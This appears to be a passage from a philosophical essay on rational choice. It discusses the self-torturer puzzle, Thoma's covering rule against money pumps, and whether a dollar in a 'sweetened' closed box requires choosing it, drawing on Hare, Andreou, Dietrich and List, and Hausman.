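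Warren Quinn's case of the self-torturer shows why preferences might not be enough. A man wears a device with a dial that he can turn up one setting each week, but never down. Each turn earns him $10,000 and adds a negligible amount of pain. He prefers each setting to the one before it, but he would gladly give back all the money to escape the last. His preferences run in a circle, so there is always some setting he prefers to the one he has. His categorial appraisals give him more guidance, because he can see that some settings are good and others terrible. But the boundaries between these categories are vague, and no single turn clearly takes him from one to the next. Andreou therefore applies the requirement to the whole series of turns, so the self-torturer has to stop at a good setting even though he would prefer to go one further.

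Thoma replies that once we judge whole series, we don't need the categories. A rule that Nicholas Miller proposed for tournaments uses only preferences. Option A *covers* option B if the person prefers A to B and also prefers A to everything she prefers B to. The rule forbids choosing a covered option.

Suppose someone prefers the beach to skiing, a city break to the beach, and skiing to a city break. A money pump would leave her skiing after paying a fee. Skiing without the fee covers that outcome, because she prefers it both to skiing with the fee and to the city break, the only option to which she prefers skiing with the fee. None of the three holidays without a fee is covered, so she may end up with any of them. In the self-torturer's case, a setting with a little pain and a good deal of money should similarly cover the agonizing settings.

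Thoma's rule works for gaps too. If the woman can reach A+, B or A, then A+ covers A, and nothing covers A+ or B. She may therefore end up with A+ or B, but must not swap her way to A, plain skiing. Sorting the options into categories wouldn't rule out this loss, since a week's skiing is presumably just as great without the dollar. Andreou has a separate principle for such losses, which forbids ending up with an option that is worse than an available alternative in one respect and otherwise identical to it. Thoma notes that this principle relies on comparing options in a single respect rather than appraising them one at a time.

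Applying Andreou's principle to the two closed boxes reproduces the original disagreement, because the boxes differ only by a dollar if we compare their prospects, but not if we compare them state by state.

### Explaining, justifying and requiring

Given all this, it is tempting to think that anyone who takes reasons seriously must side with Hare. But it is easy to run together three claims:

- Reasons explain a person's preferences.
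- Reasons justify her preferences.
- Reasons can require a choice that her preferences between outcomes leave open.

A defender of the plain box can accept that reasons explain preferences, as snow and sun explain why the woman is torn. Such explanations may even help the defender. Dietrich and List (2015), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, allow different properties to become salient in different contexts. When the boxes are closed, the dollar is the only difference she can see, so she may focus on it alone. That would explain why so many people feel they have to take the dollar, whether or not they actually have to.

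The claim about justification goes further, because people's motives can be bad reasons. Dietrich and List imagine a policy maker who wants to invade a country because this would make oil cheap. The cheap oil explains the preference but doesn't come close to justifying it. A person can also be moved by the right considerations but weigh them wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* draws a related distinction between whether someone has reason to hold an attitude and whether it coheres with her other attitudes, and the policy maker's preferences might cohere perfectly without being justified.

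Ahmed would deny that preferences need this kind of support to be rational. But someone could insist that they do and still permit choosing the plain box. The woman's reasons may justify the gap in her preferences between the holidays, and if two parents were in danger instead, her reasons might require a gap. One can hold that reasons justify or require preferences and gaps in this way but play no further role in whether a choice is rational. In Dietrich and List's theory, reasons affect choices only through preferences.

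Only the claim about requirement conflicts with the argument for permitting either box. That argument rests on the premise that a choice can be irrational only if it goes against one's preferences between outcomes. If the dollar requires her to take the sweetened box, that premise is false.

The other two claims don't show that it does. Testimony can explain and justify a jury's verdict without the judge being free to sentence on the testimony directly. If the jury can't agree, the testimony still has value, but whether anyone may act on it is a further question. The gap in the woman's preferences is like a hung jury, and Hare needs an argument that she may, and must, choose directly on the reasons and desires behind preferences.

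Schwarz distinguishes two kinds of reasons. Some are things that matter to a person in themselves, such as staying warm and dry. Others are facts that make an option a good way to get those things. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella only because umbrellas keep people dry, since most people have no basic desire for rain. Dietrich and List's theory covers the things that matter in themselves. For the woman, those are snow, sun and money, and nobody disputes them. The dispute is over whether the dollar in the sweetened box makes that box a better way to get what she wants, given that she can have the dollar only by taking the other holiday. A theory of where her preferences between holidays come from cannot settle that question.

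### Preferring a gamble for a reason

So far, acting on preference has meant acting on preferences between outcomes, but people also have preferences between gambles. Suppose the woman takes the sweetened box and explains that she preferred it because it offered the same chances of each holiday plus a dollar. She has both responded to a reason and acted on a preference between gambles.

Hausman's account of preference allows for this. On his account, people rank the immediate objects of choice as well as their consequences, and everything a person might prefer is a lottery, with a certain outcome as the limiting case. If the dollar in the sweetened box moves a woman to choose it, it does so by making her prefer that lottery to the other. So Hare's side can accept that rational people act on their preferences, as long as these include preferences between gambles. But a woman with no preference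 between the boxes can also say that she acts on her preferences when she takes the plain one. The two sides disagree about whether she ought to prefer the sweetened box. Francis and Gustafsson already frame the dispute this way, since Stochastic Dominance and Statewise Maximality are both principles about preferences between gambles.

One might object that this reconciles the views too easily, because if everything that influences a choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, counts as a preference, then almost anyone who does anything is acting on one. Hausman accepts that, on this definition, people fail to choose what they prefer only when they make random errors. Someone who defends the plain box by appealing to preferences means more than that. A box is only a means to its contents, so a preference between boxes should come from preferences between their contents.

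That demand is sensible, but a preference for the sweetened box can meet it, since the woman prefers each holiday with a dollar to the same holiday without one. So the idea that gambles are only means doesn't favour the plain box unless we again assume that only comparisons within a state count.

She may simply have no preference between the boxes. Ahmed and Thoma both want to judge people by those people's own standards, but they would probably respond to her differently. In extending the definition to uncertainty, Ahmed counts preferences between gambles among a person's tastes. If she is willing to take either box, her indifference is like not minding whether she eats avocado or broccoli, and a single choice can't show that it frustrates her ends. On Thoma's standard, it matters that she wanted money and passed up a dollar without improving her chances of getting anything else she wanted.

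Thoma's standard seems more suitable here. A taste for avocado needs no support, but an even chance of a holiday is an odd thing to want for its own sake. If the woman values the boxes only for what they might hold, there should be some reason, beyond "I just don't", why she doesn't prefer the one with the dollar. She can answer that she would have no preference between their contents however the coin landed. Francis and Gustafsson would see an overall-ranking fetish in that answer, but it is an attempt to give a reason, so a lack of preference between gambles can be a response to reasons as much as a preference can.
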